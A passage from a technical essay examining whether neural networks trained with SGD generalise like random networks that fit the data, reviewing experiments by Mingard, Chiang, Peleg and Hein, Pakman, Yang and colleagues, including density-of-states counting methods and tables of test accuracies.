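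The difference can also be reversed. If the training output must equal 0.1, the test label is wrong 42% of the time, because an output so close to zero is weak evidence of the sign of its neighbour. The difference depends on the size of the target relative to the typical outputs of random networks that get the labels right.

Conditioning on the targets for 10,000 images excludes every fit that gets even one of them right by only a small margin. This is similar to requiring a large margin, which Bernstein and colleagues argued makes random networks agree with something close to their majority vote. The 1.61% may therefore be lower than the error of random networks that merely fit the labels, so the experiment cannot show what error Guess and Check would have on this task.

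The trained networks meet yet another condition. SGD minimises squared error, but training stops as soon as every output has the right sign, when many outputs may still be far from their targets. Mingard and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats training and test labels differently, but they believe the effect is small.

Their evidence for that belief comes from the cross-entropy experiments, where the posterior conditions on labels but depends on expectation propagation, and from a direct check on the seven-input Boolean problem. For the direct check, they drew the parameters of a small network ten billion times and kept the draws that labelled 32 training inputs correctly, which gives samples from the true posterior of a finite network. They repeated this for several target functions.

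In each case SGD's probabilities correlated with the true posterior's and were of a similar order of magnitude. The squared-error approximation also correlated reasonably well with the true posterior. Expectation propagation did well on the simplest targets but gave far too low probabilities on more complex ones. With cross-entropy, SGD found the most likely functions about twice as often as the posterior predicts. Mingard and colleagues point out that doubling the probability of a dominant function can change the mean error considerably.

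This is the cleanest comparison in the study because it needs no Gaussian process and uses the right likelihood. It is also the most favourable to the hypothesis, because the prior already gave the correct answer an unusually high probability. The targets had to be functions that random networks compute fairly often, since otherwise too few of the ten billion draws would have fitted the data.

### Infinite width and small test sets

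The NNGP describes networks of infinite width, but the trained networks had 1,024 units per layer. Valle Pérez and colleagues had compared the finite-width and infinite-width priors by sampling random labellings of ten MNIST images, and found very good agreement. But ten images have only 1,024 possible labellings. Conditioning on 10,000 images involves probabilities hundreds of orders of magnitude smaller, and small errors per image can add up.

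Infinite width also rules out feature learning, whereas a trained network of ordinary width can adapt its hidden layers to the task. On the digit task, the NNGP already classifies over 98% of images correctly, so learned features can make little difference. A harder task would better test whether feature learning changes how often trained networks find each function, relative to what the posterior predicts.

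Gaussian processes and trained networks both generalise well, and it would be a strange coincidence if they did so for unrelated reasons. This is a fair argument that they share a bias, but it doesn't show that they have the same distribution over functions or how large the optimiser's contribution is.

The match also depends on the choice of prior. The close match in the 2018 Boolean test came from a prior with weight and bias scales of 10, and the correlation was much worse with scales of 1. Valle Pérez and colleagues also measured the variance of weights after training and found it about ten times smaller than they had assumed. With the measured value, their bound rose above 50%. They suggested that SGD might favour better solutions than the prior alone does, but noted that the variance after training need not be that of the best prior. In the later study, Mingard and colleagues removed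 most of the freedom in choosing the prior by basing it on the initialisation.

The small test sets limit the method to easy problems. Estimating a function's probability by counting requires seeing the function more than once. If a network got each of 100 test images wrong 30% of the time, independently, its most common function would have a probability of 0.7^100 and would appear about once in three million billion runs. For the film reviews, Mingard and colleagues removed the most common words so that some functions would recur. They accept that the optimiser may have a larger effect on problems with higher error, where counting functions no longer works.

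### Later comparisons of weights

More recent theory compares the distributions over weights. In *Almost Bayesian*, Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025) model late training as diffusion through a porous material, in which some regions are harder to reach than others. Under reasonable settings for SGD, they find that the distribution of weights settles locally into a tempered posterior (one at a temperature other than 1), corrected for how accessible each region is. They report supporting experiments on several models and datasets. The correction adds a factor besides volume, since SGD can reach one region more easily than another of the same size.

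*Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) finds that, in a model that can be solved exactly, SGD's long-run distribution lies on a one-dimensional subspace of the weights, whereas the posterior spreads over the whole space. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between them, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, is therefore infinite. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) also concludes that SGD's density over weights is not Bayesian on small scales, even setting aside the time SGD would take to reach equilibrium.

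These results are compatible with the match that Mingard and colleagues found. Weights can lie on a set of zero volume while the functions they compute occur exactly as often as the posterior predicts, as in the two-weight classifier with its length fixed at 1. But the results rule out the simplest explanation of the match, that SGD samples the weights themselves from the posterior.

### Frequencies and the course of training

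If training roughly samples the posterior, one can predict what a network will learn from the prior and the data, without following training step by step. *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, a post about AI alignment, argues that this kind of reasoning works when path dependence is low, meaning that small changes during training don't strongly affect how the final model behaves on new data. When path dependence is high, one has to know which features the network learned first, but checks on a half-trained model then reveal more about the finished one. The post leaves open which case describes real networks.

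The function counts are only partial evidence on this, because they come from runs that differ only in their random starts and batches. Suppose a function has a probability of 10^−15 under both the posterior and ordinary training. A deliberate change early in training, such as a hundred steps with a strong penalty on large weights, could still steer most runs to that function. This could not be predicted from P_OPT for the unmodified procedure, which would match the posterior perfectly.

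## Do random networks that fit the data generalise as well as trained ones?

Random networks that fit the data generalise worse than trained ones when there are only a few dozen training images. Random networks that fit 16 images of handwritten digits label about 83% of new images correctly, while networks trained with SGD from a standard initialisation reach about 96%. An earlier experiment found that the two generalised about equally well, but it started SGD from unusually large weights.

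These experiments use Guess and Check, so the random networks that fit the data are exact samples from the posterior for a finite network, but the training sets have to be very small.

### Training without gradients

In *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* (2020), Huang, Emam and colleagues trained an image network with 13 methods, 11 of them gradient-based. The networks from all 13 generalised far better than a linear model. The team attributed this largely to the geometry of the loss function rather than to the choice of optimiser alone. Two of the team, Goldblum and Goldstein, later worked with Chiang and colleagues on the 2023 paper that introduced Guess and Check.

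Chiang, Ni and colleagues describe their set-up in *Loss landscape is all you need*, the slides for a talk on that paper. They used LeNet, a small convolutional network with more than 10,000 parameters, to tell apart two classes of image from MNIST or CIFAR-10, working from between 2 and 32 training examples. For Guess and Check, they drew every weight uniformly between −1 and 1. The network is large enough to fit the training examples and still misclassify 10,000 test images, so good test accuracy was not guaranteed.

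The random fits did much better than linear models, and about as well as SGD when the networks compared had similar training losses. Wider networks also did better. The slides conclude that "volume bias alone allows neural network to generalize in low data regime". The paper, as quoted in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, says more cautiously that implicit bias "may arise from the volume disparity of different basins in the loss landscape".

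For larger training sets and more classes, Chiang and colleagues used two other gradient-free methods. Pattern Search changes one parameter at a time, and Random Greedy Search tries random settings near the best one found so far. Both generalised about as well as SGD. This does not directly support the volume hypothesis, a limitation stated in the slides. Both methods move step by step from a starting point, so each has its own optimiser distribution, which need not match the posterior any better than SGD's does.

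### What a match at equal loss leaves out

Among networks that fit the data, the ordinary training loss says little about the classifier. Let g(x) be the network's output for class +1 minus its output for class −1, and let y be the correct label. The logistic loss on one example is

log(1 + e^(−y g(x)))

If y g(x) is 1, the loss is 0.31. Multiplying the last layer's weights by 10 reduces the loss to 0.00005 without changing any predicted label. Chiang and colleagues therefore normalised each layer's weights before computing the loss, for both random and trained networks. They then binned the networks by normalised loss and compared test accuracy within each bin.

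Most random fits landed in the bins with higher loss. According to the slides, SGD would do "much much better" if the networks were not binned by loss. The comparison without bins matters because the posterior includes all the fits, in the proportions that random sampling produces.

Suppose networks with low normalised loss have a test error of 5% and those with high normalised loss have 20%, whichever method found them. If 10% of random fits and 90% of trained networks have low loss, the mean error is 18.5% for random fits and 6.5% for trained networks. The two methods have the same error within each bin, yet trained networks make about a third as many mistakes overall. Averaged over each bin, p_bias is 9 at low loss and about 0.11 at high loss. A match within bins would therefore show that SGD's advantage comes from reaching lower normalised loss, but it would not show that the advantage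 is small.

### The same random networks, a different start for SGD

Peleg and Hein repeated the experiment with different initialisations. They chose eight images of the digit 0 and eight of the digit 7, and generated 2,000 LeNets with each method, all of which labelled the 16 images correctly. The test set contained 2,008 images. SGD ran for 60 epochs with batches of two images and a fixed learning rate, without weight decay or altered copies of the images. They discarded the few runs that did not end with zero training error.

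With starting weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, as in Chiang and colleagues' earlier experiments, SGD averaged 83.6% accuracy on the test set and the random fits averaged 82.8%. With better-scaled starting weights, SGD reached 96.3%, while the random fits' accuracy hardly changed. One of the better scalings was Kaiming initialisation, the usual choice in practice, which scales each layer's weights according to its number of inputs.

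The near tie at the large scale occurs without loss bins, which is hard to reconcile with the remark in the slides that SGD would be far ahead without them. The two groups may have trained their networks differently, for instance with other learning rates. The tie disappears with a standard initialisation. Peleg and Hein found the same pattern with 4 and 32 training images, with the digits 3 and 5, and with two pairs of classes from CIFAR-10.

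Random sampling ignores the weight scale because rescaling a layer of a ReLU network never changes a label. If the network has no bias terms (constants added to a unit's input), multiplying the weights of layer *l* by a positive number c gives

f(W₁, …, cW_l, …, W_L, x) = c f(W₁, …, W_l, …, W_L, x)

LeNet has five layers. Drawing its weights between −0.2 and 0.2 instead of −1 and 1 divides each weight by 5 and the outputs by 5⁵, or 3,125. The two distributions of weights therefore give exactly the same prior over functions. (The parameter counts in Peleg and Hein's appendix include bias terms, so the invariance is exact only if those are zero in the random networks. In the experiment, the accuracy of the random fits was similar for every initialisation.)

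For SGD, the size of the outputs matters a great deal. The slope of the logistic loss with respect to y g(x) is

−1 / (1 + e^(y g(x)))

When a network with small weights only just classifies an image correctly, with y g(x) = 0.01, the slope of the loss is about −0.5, so training continues to push the output in the right direction. Multiplying all the weights by 5 raises y g(x) to 31.25 and changes the slope to about −3 × 10^(−14). The output also becomes 625 times more sensitive to each weight, but the gradient is still about 30 billion times smaller than before. The network still gives the image the same label, but the image now has almost no effect on SGD's updates.

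Large starting weights therefore have much the same effect as stopping at the first fit. While an image is misclassified, its gradient is large and SGD changes the weights quickly. Once every image is classified correctly, the gradients nearly vanish and the weights change little in the remaining epochs. Peleg and Hein observed this when they tracked the size of the gradient during training. The resulting networks have small margins, like the two-weight classifier in the runs that stopped at the edge of the arc.

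This experiment is a good test of the bias term because the prior over classifiers stays fixed, whereas changing the weight scale of the tanh networks discussed earlier also changed their prior. The gain of almost 13 percentage points must therefore come from p_bias.

I think Peleg and Hein were right to change the initialisation to a better-scaled one, especially as this leaves the random fits unchanged. Chiang and colleagues drew their guesses and their starting weights from the same distribution, which is a natural way to set up the comparison. But they wanted to explain why ordinary training generalises, and ordinary training does not start from weights of that size.

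Whether SGD's contribution is "secondary" depends partly on whether one measures improvement in percentage points or as a ratio. Labelling the test images by coin flips gives an error of 50%, random fits have an error of 17.2%, and properly initialised SGD has an error of 3.7%. The prior therefore removes more percentage points of error than SGD (32.8 against 13.5), but SGD reduces the error by a larger factor (4.6 against 2.9). By either measure, random fits generalise well above chance, and Madhow and Wang (2026) prove a version of this claim in *Deep lifts* for data that a much smaller network can explain.

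### Starting SGD from a random fit

Peleg and Hein also ran SGD from 500 LeNets that already labelled the 16 digits correctly, which they had found by Guess and Check with weights drawn at the Kaiming scale. The mean test accuracy rose from 82.5% to 95%, and almost every network improved. The final networks had about the same accuracies and normalised losses as those trained from ordinary random starts.

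Training accuracy was already 100%, so the improvement cannot come from fitting more training labels. SGD kept lowering the loss and moved the networks from typical parts of the fitting set to parts that random sampling rarely reaches. Peleg and Hein conclude that the networks that fit the data and generalise as well as SGD's occupy a small volume of parameter space.

The result also shows that this posterior is not the equilibrium distribution of SGD at these settings, which rules out one way SGD could have sampled from it. If it were the equilibrium, networks drawn from it would still follow it after SGD training. Individual networks would change, but their mean accuracy would stay at 82.5%, apart from chance variation. Instead, the mean rose by more than 12 points.

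Mingard and colleagues' stopping rule would have ended these runs almost immediately, which may partly explain why their digit experiment shows a much smaller difference between SGD and the posterior. The two studies also used very different amounts of data, and Mingard and colleagues conditioned their posterior on outputs near the targets, so the results do not directly contradict each other.

A test by Peleg and Hein suggests that SGD's advantage comes from more than reaching a lower normalised loss, contrary to what the binned results of Chiang and colleagues suggested. After a single epoch from a well-scaled start, the SGD networks had normalised losses similar to those of random fits, but SGD still had the higher average accuracy within each loss bin.

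### Two ways to normalise the loss

The groups also disagree about how to normalise the loss, which affects what they conclude about width. Chiang and colleagues divide the output by the product of the layers' Frobenius norms:

γ(x) = g(x) / (‖W₁‖_F × … × ‖W_L‖_F)

The Frobenius norm of a matrix is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Scaling up a layer multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same number, so γ does not change. The logistic loss then uses γ(x) in place of g(x).

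Peleg and Hein prefer to divide by the Lipschitz constant L(g), which is the fastest rate at which g can change as the input moves:

ρ(x) = g(x) / L(g)

This has a direct link to the margin. Let z be any point on the decision boundary, where g(z) = 0. Moving from x to z changes the output by |g(x)|, and the output cannot change faster than L(g) per unit of distance. Hence

|g(x)| ≤ L(g) × ‖x − z‖

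Dividing by L(g) shows that the distance from x to the boundary is at least |ρ(x)|, so a training example with a large ρ must have a large margin.

The product of Frobenius norms is also an upper limit on L(g), up to a constant factor, but it can be far too high. The layers' spectral norms, which measure how much each layer can stretch the distance between two inputs, limit L(g) more closely. For example, if five layers each pass on 25 signals unchanged, each layer has a spectral norm of 1 but a Frobenius norm of √25 = 5, so the product of the Frobenius norms is 3,125. With 100 signals, the Frobenius norm is 10 and the product is 100,000. For the same output g(x), γ is 32 times smaller in the wider network, although neither network stretches distances.

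A bin with a fixed range of γ can therefore contain different kinds of network at different widths. In a wide network, a fit may need an unusually large margin to fall in the same bin as an ordinary fit in a narrow network. This would explain why Chiang and colleagues found that random fits improve with width. Peleg and Hein reproduced that improvement with the Frobenius normalisation. When they used their own normalisation on the same kinds of network, random fits within a fixed bin became less accurate as width increased.

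Their version also has a weakness. The Lipschitz constant of a neural network is hard to compute, so they estimate it by the largest slope of g at any training or test image. The true maximum may lie elsewhere. If it does, the estimate is too low, ρ is too high, and the guarantee about distance no longer holds. They therefore base their main conclusions on the average test accuracy of all the fits, which needs no normalisation, so this dispute does not affect the figures of 82.8% and 96.3%.

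### Width helps only the trained networks

For their experiments on width, Peleg and Hein used two tasks, telling 0 from 7 in MNIST and birds from ships in CIFAR-10. They shrank every layer of LeNet, going from 43,746 parameters at full size down to 269 for the digit task. They also tested a fully connected network and a small residual network. For each method and training-set size, they collected 100 networks that fit the data, and repeated this with four different sets of training images.

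Networks trained with SGD generalised better with width in every case. Random networks that fit the training data stayed about the same, apart from a slight gain for LeNet on birds and ships up to a third of its full width. The probability that a random network fits the training data did not change with width. Margins grew strongly with width for the trained networks but only slightly for the random fits.

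The learnability distribution has about the same mean at every width, but the trained-model distribution improves as width increases. Any benefit of extra width for these networks therefore comes through the bias term. Wider networks also have many more ways to overfit, but this doesn't appear to harm the random fits.

Peleg and Hein then trained the narrowest network on 400 images instead of a few dozen. SGD still fit them all, and test accuracy was much higher. So even the narrowest network has parameter settings that generalise well, and these also fit any small training set drawn from the 400 images. SGD does not find them when it has little data. Peleg and Hein ask whether another optimiser could, which would reduce the need for large networks.

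Pakman and colleagues found that, in networks whose weights are all +1 or −1, the typical random fit was more accurate in the wider network in five of six comparisons, usually by one to three percentage points. Peleg and Hein's finding that width leaves random fits unchanged may therefore not apply to every architecture. Pakman and colleagues suspect that the results differ because of the particular networks or datasets.

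### Depth hurts both

To study depth, Peleg and Hein started with a LeNet at a third of its full width, with two convolutional and three fully connected layers. They removed layers one at a time, largest first, until one of each kind was left. Random networks that fit the training data were consistently less accurate when they were deeper. Trained networks also got worse with depth or stayed about the same, depending on the architecture and the task. As depth increased, margins shrank for both random and trained networks, and random networks fit the training data less often.

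Peleg and Hein attribute the harm from extra depth to the architecture, since it appears without any training. This is a convincing explanation for the random fits but only a partial one for the trained networks, because the bias term can change as layers are added. On the easy task of telling 0 from 7, extra depth hurt the random fits but hardly affected LeNet trained with SGD. The gap between the two therefore widened, which means that the bias term had a larger effect in the deeper networks. On harder tasks, such as telling 3 from 5, extra depth also hurt the networks trained with SGD.

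These results apply to very small training sets. Deep networks generalise well when there is enough data, and Peleg and Hein suspect that random deep networks do too. They cannot test this because sampling would take too much computation. Pakman and colleagues found mixed effects of depth in their networks.

### How fast the cost grows

The cost of Guess and Check depends on how well random fits generalise. Let P(S) be the probability that a random network fits the training set, and add one more example. To fit the larger set, a network must fit the old one and also label the new example correctly, so

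P(S and the new example) = P(S) × (share of random fits that label the new example correctly)

Averaged over new examples, that share is the test accuracy of the random fits. Each extra example doubles the expected number of guesses at 50% accuracy, but raises it by only about 20% at 83%. The number of guesses still grows exponentially while the accuracy stays the same, but the growth slows as the accuracy improves.

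This helps explain why the experiments can use more training images on some tasks than on others. The main experiments use up to 32 digits or 24 photographs. For the easy pair 0 and 7, Peleg and Hein's appendix goes up to 128 images, with consistent results. If random networks fit 128 images no more often than coin flips do, a single success would take about 3 × 10^38 guesses. Going from 16 to 128 images multiplies the number of guesses needed by more than a billion if random networks that fit the training data stay 83% accurate on new images, but only by about 300 if they stay 95% accurate.

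Guess and Check needs more tries to fit the data when there are more classes. With ten classes, random labels match 30 examples about once in 10^30 tries, against once in a billion for two classes. Guess and Check is therefore impractical for ten-class problems with hundreds of examples. Pakman and colleagues estimated the density of states by another method and found that SGD's advantage generally shrinks as the training set grows. In their 2026 account of the dispute, they mention Peleg and Hein's objections about initialisation and normalisation but no reply from Chiang and colleagues.

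Random guessing can find good networks with little compute when the guesses are close to a trained network's weights. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, added small random changes to the weights of large language models, kept the 50 versions that scored best on a task, and combined their answers by voting. For models with up to 8 billion parameters, this mostly matched or beat standard methods of further training on a task. A larger share of the random changes improved performance in larger models. But these guesses come from a narrow region around weights that gradient descent found, so their success is weak evidence about random fits drawn from the prior. Gan and Isola found no comparable density of good solutions around untrained weights.

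## Does the gap shrink as the training set grows?

The gap between random fits and trained networks, in percentage points, mostly shrinks as the training set grows from 30 to 600 images, but it does not disappear. The ratio of their error rates can grow over the same range.

Guess and Check is too slow for such comparisons, so these results come from a method that physicists invented to count how many states a material has at each energy.

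### Counting networks without guessing

For a network with N weights, all +1 or −1, the density of states g(A, Q) is the number of its 2^N settings that get A training images and Q test images right. With D training images, the settings with A = D are the perfect fits, and dividing by their total number gives the learnability distribution:

p(Q|S) = g(D, Q) / (g(D, 0) + g(D, 1) + …)

Counting the settings one by one is infeasible, because even 100 binary weights have about 1.3 × 10^30 settings (Mele, Menichetti and colleagues, 2024, *Density of states in neural networks*). At one setting per nanosecond, visiting them all would take more than 10^13 years. A random walk that flips a few weights at a time and accepts every change does no better at finding good fits, because it spends nearly all its time among the most common networks, which get many labels wrong.

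Wang and Landau, in *An efficient, multiple range random walk algorithm*, make the walk avoid common states. Applied to networks, their algorithm groups the settings into bins by A and Q and starts with an estimate of g = 1 for every bin. At each step it flips a few random weights, computes the new accuracies A′ and Q′, and accepts the change with probability

min(1, g(A, Q) / g(A′, Q′))

Whether or not it accepts, it then multiplies the estimate for the current bin by a factor f, which starts at e ≈ 2.718, and adds 1 to that bin's visit count.

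If the estimates were exact, the walk would visit each setting with probability proportional to 1/g, where g is the number of settings in its bin. Every bin would then receive the same share of visits, because g × 1/g = 1, and the histogram of visits would be flat.

Suppose 999,000 settings are in a common bin and 1,000 are in a rare one, and each proposal picks a setting at random. A walk that accepts every proposal spends 0.1% of its time in the rare bin. With the correct values of g, the walk accepts every proposal to enter the rare bin but only one in 999 proposals to leave it, so it spends half its time in each bin.

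Nobody knows the correct values at the start, but the updates soon bring the estimates close to them. At first the walk is almost always in the common bin, and each visit multiplies that bin's estimate by e. Once the common bin has had seven more visits than the rare one, the estimated ratio is e^7, or about 1,100, which is near the true ratio of 999. If an estimate later falls too low, the walk visits that bin more often and the estimate rises.

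With f = e, however, each visit changes the estimate by a factor of 2.7, which is too coarse for an accurate result. So once every bin has at least 80% of the average number of visits, the algorithm resets the counts to zero, replaces f with its square root and continues. Pakman and colleagues stop when ln f is at most 2^(−17), which takes 17 square roots. By then, a visit changes an estimate by less than 0.001%. (A variant described in *Fast algorithm to calculate density of states* eventually reduces the size of the updates in proportion to 1/t, where t is time.)

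The algorithm gives only the ratios between bins. If the walk covers every bin, scaling the numbers to add up to 2^N gives their absolute values. The learnability distribution depends only on the ratios among perfect fits.

Large problems need several walks at once. Vogel, Li and colleagues (2013), in *A generic, hierarchical framework for massively parallel Wang-Landau sampling*, divide the range of energies into overlapping windows and run separate walks in each. Windows can introduce an error, however. If two groups of states in the same window are connected only through states outside it, a walk confined to the window can never get from one group to the other. Vogel and colleagues therefore let walks in neighbouring windows exchange states. If walk i is at state x, walk j is at state y, and both states lie in the overlap, the walks swap with probability

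min(1, [g_i(x) g_j(y)] / [g_i(y) g_j(x)])

where g_i(x) is walk i's current estimate for the bin that contains x. A state can then travel through the whole range. This is called replica exchange.

### Small networks in which random sampling wins

*Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (Zhang, 2022) applied the Wang-Landau method to a toy problem with 40 training points on two arms of a spiral. The ReLU networks had three or four hidden layers of six or eight units, and every parameter was restricted to a fixed range around zero. Random sampling gave higher test accuracy than training with Adam. Networks trained with Adam got 71 to 78% of the test points right, while the average over all networks with the same training loss, weighted by volume, was 83 to 87%.

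Yang, Zhang and colleagues extended the approach to real data in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability* (2025; final version in *npj Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Changing one parameter at a time is too slow for larger networks, so they simulated a network as a collection of atoms. The parameters are the atoms' positions and the training loss is their energy, so the slope of the loss moves all the parameters at once.

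Yang and colleagues' training sets ranged from 40 spiral points to 2,500 photographs of deer and frogs, and included 250 MNIST digits, about 450 polymers and 730 house sales. At low training loss, typical networks usually predicted better than SGD-trained networks with the same loss, and otherwise did about equally well. Yang and colleagues call this the high-entropy advantage, because entropy is the logarithm of volume. On the digits, at a loss of about 0.04, typical networks reached 76% accuracy and SGD-trained networks reached 68%.

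A long run of Langevin dynamics at low temperature served as a check on the digit result. The test accuracy slowly rose towards 76%. It rose even among moments when the training loss was between 0.04 and 0.041, so the falling loss doesn't fully explain the rise.

The advantage of typical networks over trained ones was smaller in wider networks. In one task, networks with two hidden layers learned a spiral-shaped function from up to 250 points. Typical networks were clearly better than trained ones at a width of 30, but the difference disappeared at a width of 1,000, with just over a million parameters. The trained networks used Adam for this task because SGD did much worse. The other tasks showed a similar trend. This agrees with Peleg and Hein's finding that extra width helps trained networks but not random fits.

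A follow-up, *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, reports an even larger high-entropy advantage in grokking, where a network fits its training data early but generalises only much later. It compares gradient-based training to cooling a material too fast, with the parameters getting trapped in fits that generalise badly.

All these comparisons match networks by training loss, as Chiang and colleagues do with their loss bins, and a low loss is a stricter condition than a perfect fit. In the spiral task of Yang and colleagues, typical accuracy rose rapidly once the loss fell below about 0.6 and levelled off at a loss of around 0.05. When the weights are confined to a bounded region, as in Zhang's experiment, a very low loss requires larger margins than a perfect fit does. The 76% is therefore not an estimate of Guess and Check's accuracy on those 250 digits, which could be considerably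 lower.

### Binary networks trained on up to 600 images

Pakman and colleagues count perfect fits instead. Their base network has one convolutional layer, a hidden layer of 64 units, and 75,958 weights, all +1 or −1. The deeper network has a second convolutional layer, and the wider one has 128 hidden units and 151,862 weights. The task is to sort MNIST digits or Fashion-MNIST clothing into ten classes after training on 30, 300 or 600 images, split equally among the classes.

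For comparison, they trained the same networks with BinaryConnect, which updates real-valued weights but uses only their signs to compute the output. They used Adam to set the step sizes. The version they call gradient descent uses the whole training set at every step, while SGD uses batches of 5, 30 or 60 images.

The test accuracy reported for random fits is the one at which g(D, Q) is highest. The counts fall so fast on either side of this peak that nearly all random fits have an accuracy close to it. Each estimate for 300 or 600 images took 11 to 27 days on workstations with four or six graphics processors.

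The table gives test accuracy in per cent after training on 30 / 300 / 600 images.

| Data and network | Random fits | Gradient descent | SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, base | 28.5 / 66.6 / 75.0 | 58.7 / 83.2 / 88.5 | 55.9 / 78.3 / 81.7 |
| Digits, deeper | 29.5 / 70.5 / 72.9 | 55.2 / 78.8 / 85.5 | 46.2 / 77.0 / 80.0 |
| Digits, wider | 30.9 / 68.7 / 77.1 | 59.5 / 84.1 / 89.0 | 58.0 / 83.6 / 87.3 |
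| Clothing, base | 31.7 / 62.1 / 67.3 | 58.8 / 76.5 / 76.4 | 56.3 / 69.4 / 75.7 |
| Clothing, deeper | 32.4 / 61.5 / 65.6 | 53.6 / 72.8 / 71.0 | 49.9 / 67.6 / 72.4 |
| Clothing, wider | 33.4 / 62.0 / 68.1 | 61.2 / 77.5 / 79.6 | 59.0 / 76.9 / 79.8 |

From 30 to 300 images, the gap between trained networks and random fits shrinks in all 12 comparisons. From 300 to 600, it shrinks in eight and widens in four: both training methods on digits with the deeper network, and SGD on clothing with the base and deeper networks. The largest increase is from 8.3 to 12.6 points, for gradient descent on digits. At 600 images, the trained networks are still 5 to 14 points ahead in all 12 comparisons. Pakman and colleagues write in the paper that the advantage "generally diminishes", which is more accurate than their abstract on the conference website, which omits "generally".

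Some of the changes may be due to unstable training. On digits, gradient descent with the deeper network scored 78.8 ± 5.8% with 300 images and 85.5 ± 4.3% with 600. On clothing, doubling the data from 300 to 600 images did not improve gradient descent's accuracy with the base network, and accuracy fell by almost two points with the deeper one. The gap on clothing shrank for both networks, but it would have shrunk less if gradient descent's accuracy had risen with the extra images.

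Gradient descent did better than SGD in 16 of the 18 settings. The advantage over random fits therefore does not depend on the noise from small batches.

### Why random fits improve with data

A network that labels a fraction q of new images correctly fits D independent training examples with probability q^D. Averaged over training sets, the number of settings with accuracy q that fit all D examples is therefore

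G(q) × q^D

where G(q) is the number of all settings with that accuracy, whether or not they fit. More data shifts the balance towards accurate networks. Going from 300 to 600 examples, for instance, multiplies the number of fits with 76% accuracy by 53 times as much as the number with 75%, because (0.76/0.75)^300 ≈ 53. No optimiser is involved.

The same formula may explain why the peak should sharpen as D grows, because the logarithm of the count contains the term D ln q, which curves downwards more strongly when D is larger. Pakman and colleagues found sharper peaks with more data for every network and both datasets, and they interpret this as volume effects emerging as the data increase. But a sharper peak only means that random fits have more similar accuracies. The peak could still be well below the accuracy of trained networks, as it still is at 600 images.

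### Percentage points or ratios?

If two methods both approach perfect accuracy, the gap between them in percentage points must shrink to zero, even if one still makes several times as many errors as the other. For example, if their error rates fall from 40% and 20% to 4% and 1%, the gap shrinks from 20 points to 3, but the worse method goes from making twice as many errors as the better one to making four times as many.

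For the base network on digits, random fits make 1.7 times as many mistakes as gradient descent with 30 training images, 2.0 times as many with 300 and 2.2 times as many with 600. The ratio also rises between 30 and 600 images for the deeper network (from 1.6 to 1.9) and the wider one (from 1.7 to 2.1). On clothing, the ratio falls for all three networks, for example from 1.7 to 1.4 for the base network.

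On these data, whether random fits catch up in relative terms depends on the dataset and on how well the trained networks were optimised. Against SGD, the ratio for the base network on digits falls from 1.6 to 1.4, because SGD improves less than gradient descent between 30 and 600 images.

Which low-data experiment shows the larger effect depends on the measure. The base network's gap at 30 digits is more than twice Peleg and Hein's in points (30 against 13.5), but its error ratio is much smaller (1.7 against 4.6).

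At 300 images, replacing random sampling with gradient training improves accuracy more than doubling the data does. In all six rows of the table, random fits to 600 images are less accurate than networks trained on 300, with either training method.

A measure more favourable to volume is the share of gradient descent's improvement over chance (10% accuracy with ten classes) that random fits also achieve. For the base network on digits, this share is 38% at 30 training images, 77% at 300 and 83% at 600. This supports the view of Pakman and colleagues that the optimiser matters most when data are scarce. It is also consistent with the rising error ratio, because the prior can account for most of the improvement over chance while the optimiser still halves the remaining errors.

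### Does data size explain the conflicting results?

Pakman and colleagues propose that Peleg and Hein's results differ from those of Yang and colleagues because the training sets differ in size. They place Yang and colleagues' experiments in a "high sample regime".

That description does not fit the experiments well. The spiral task had only 40 training points, about as many as Peleg and Hein's largest main experiments, yet typical networks beat SGD by a wide margin. Data size also cannot explain why the ten-class digit experiments gave opposite results with training sets of similar size. Typical networks were 8 points ahead of SGD with 250 MNIST images, while the random fits of Pakman and colleagues were between 6 and 17 points behind the trained networks with 300 images.

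Network size is a more likely cause. The digit network of Yang and colleagues had 362 parameters, about 1/200 as many as the base network of Pakman and colleagues, and SGD reached only 68% accuracy with it. The larger binary networks reached between 77 and 84% after training on 300 images. Most of the reversal therefore comes from SGD doing much worse with the small network. Yang and colleagues also found that typical networks lost their advantage as width increased.

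The rest may come from what each study conditions on. Typical networks scored 76% in the study that required a low loss, and between 67 and 71% in the one that required only correct labels. The studies also used different architectures, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of the condition. One could test that effect by estimating the average score under each condition for the same network and images.

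### Binary weights and a restricted range

Binary weights remove the need to choose a weight scale for the random networks, but Mele and colleagues note that they also make it much harder to find weights that fit, even in a single-layer network. If BinaryConnect finds worse solutions than ordinary training would, the measured gaps understate gradient descent's advantage in ordinary networks. But continuous weights could also change the accuracy of random fits, so it is unclear whether the gaps would be larger or smaller with them.

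To keep the computation manageable, Pakman and colleagues restricted the walks to networks with at most five training errors and test accuracy within a range of ten percentage points. They used trial runs to place this range around the peak. For the base network on 300 digits, the range was about 62 to 72%, while gradient descent reached 83.2%.

In 15 of the 18 settings, gradient descent was more than ten points above the peak, so it was outside any such range. The experiment shows how good most random fits are, but usually not how rare it is for one to be as good as the trained networks. Without that number, we cannot tell whether the fits gradient descent finds are a thousand times rarer than typical ones or 10^100 times rarer.

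The restriction could also bias the peak itself, as Vogel and colleagues warn. At 600 images, a walk can only pass through networks that get at least 595 of them right. If some perfect fits are connected to the rest only through networks with more than five errors, the walk may never reach them. In the example that Pakman and colleagues show, the windows divide only the range of test accuracy, so swapping networks between them would not help the walk cross this barrier. They also show four independent runs for one network, but those use 30 images, so a network may get a sixth of the training set wrong and the barrier is lower.

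### What larger training sets might show

Ordinary training sets are much larger than 600 images. MNIST has 60,000, and the table is consistent with very different guesses about the errors at that size. When the training set grows from 300 to 600 digits, the base network's error falls by 25% for random fits and by 32% for gradient descent. If every further doubling had the same effect, the errors at 60,000 images would be about 3.7% for random fits and 0.9% for gradient descent. The gap would be less than three percentage points, but random fits would make about four times as many mistakes.

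For the wider network on clothing, the error of random fits falls by 16% from 300 to 600 images, and that of gradient descent falls by 9%. If each further doubling reduced the errors by the same percentages, they would be equal at about 34,000 images, and random fits would do better beyond that. Each projection is based on two training-set sizes, so neither is a forecast, but they show that the results up to 600 images leave open which method would do better on much larger training sets.

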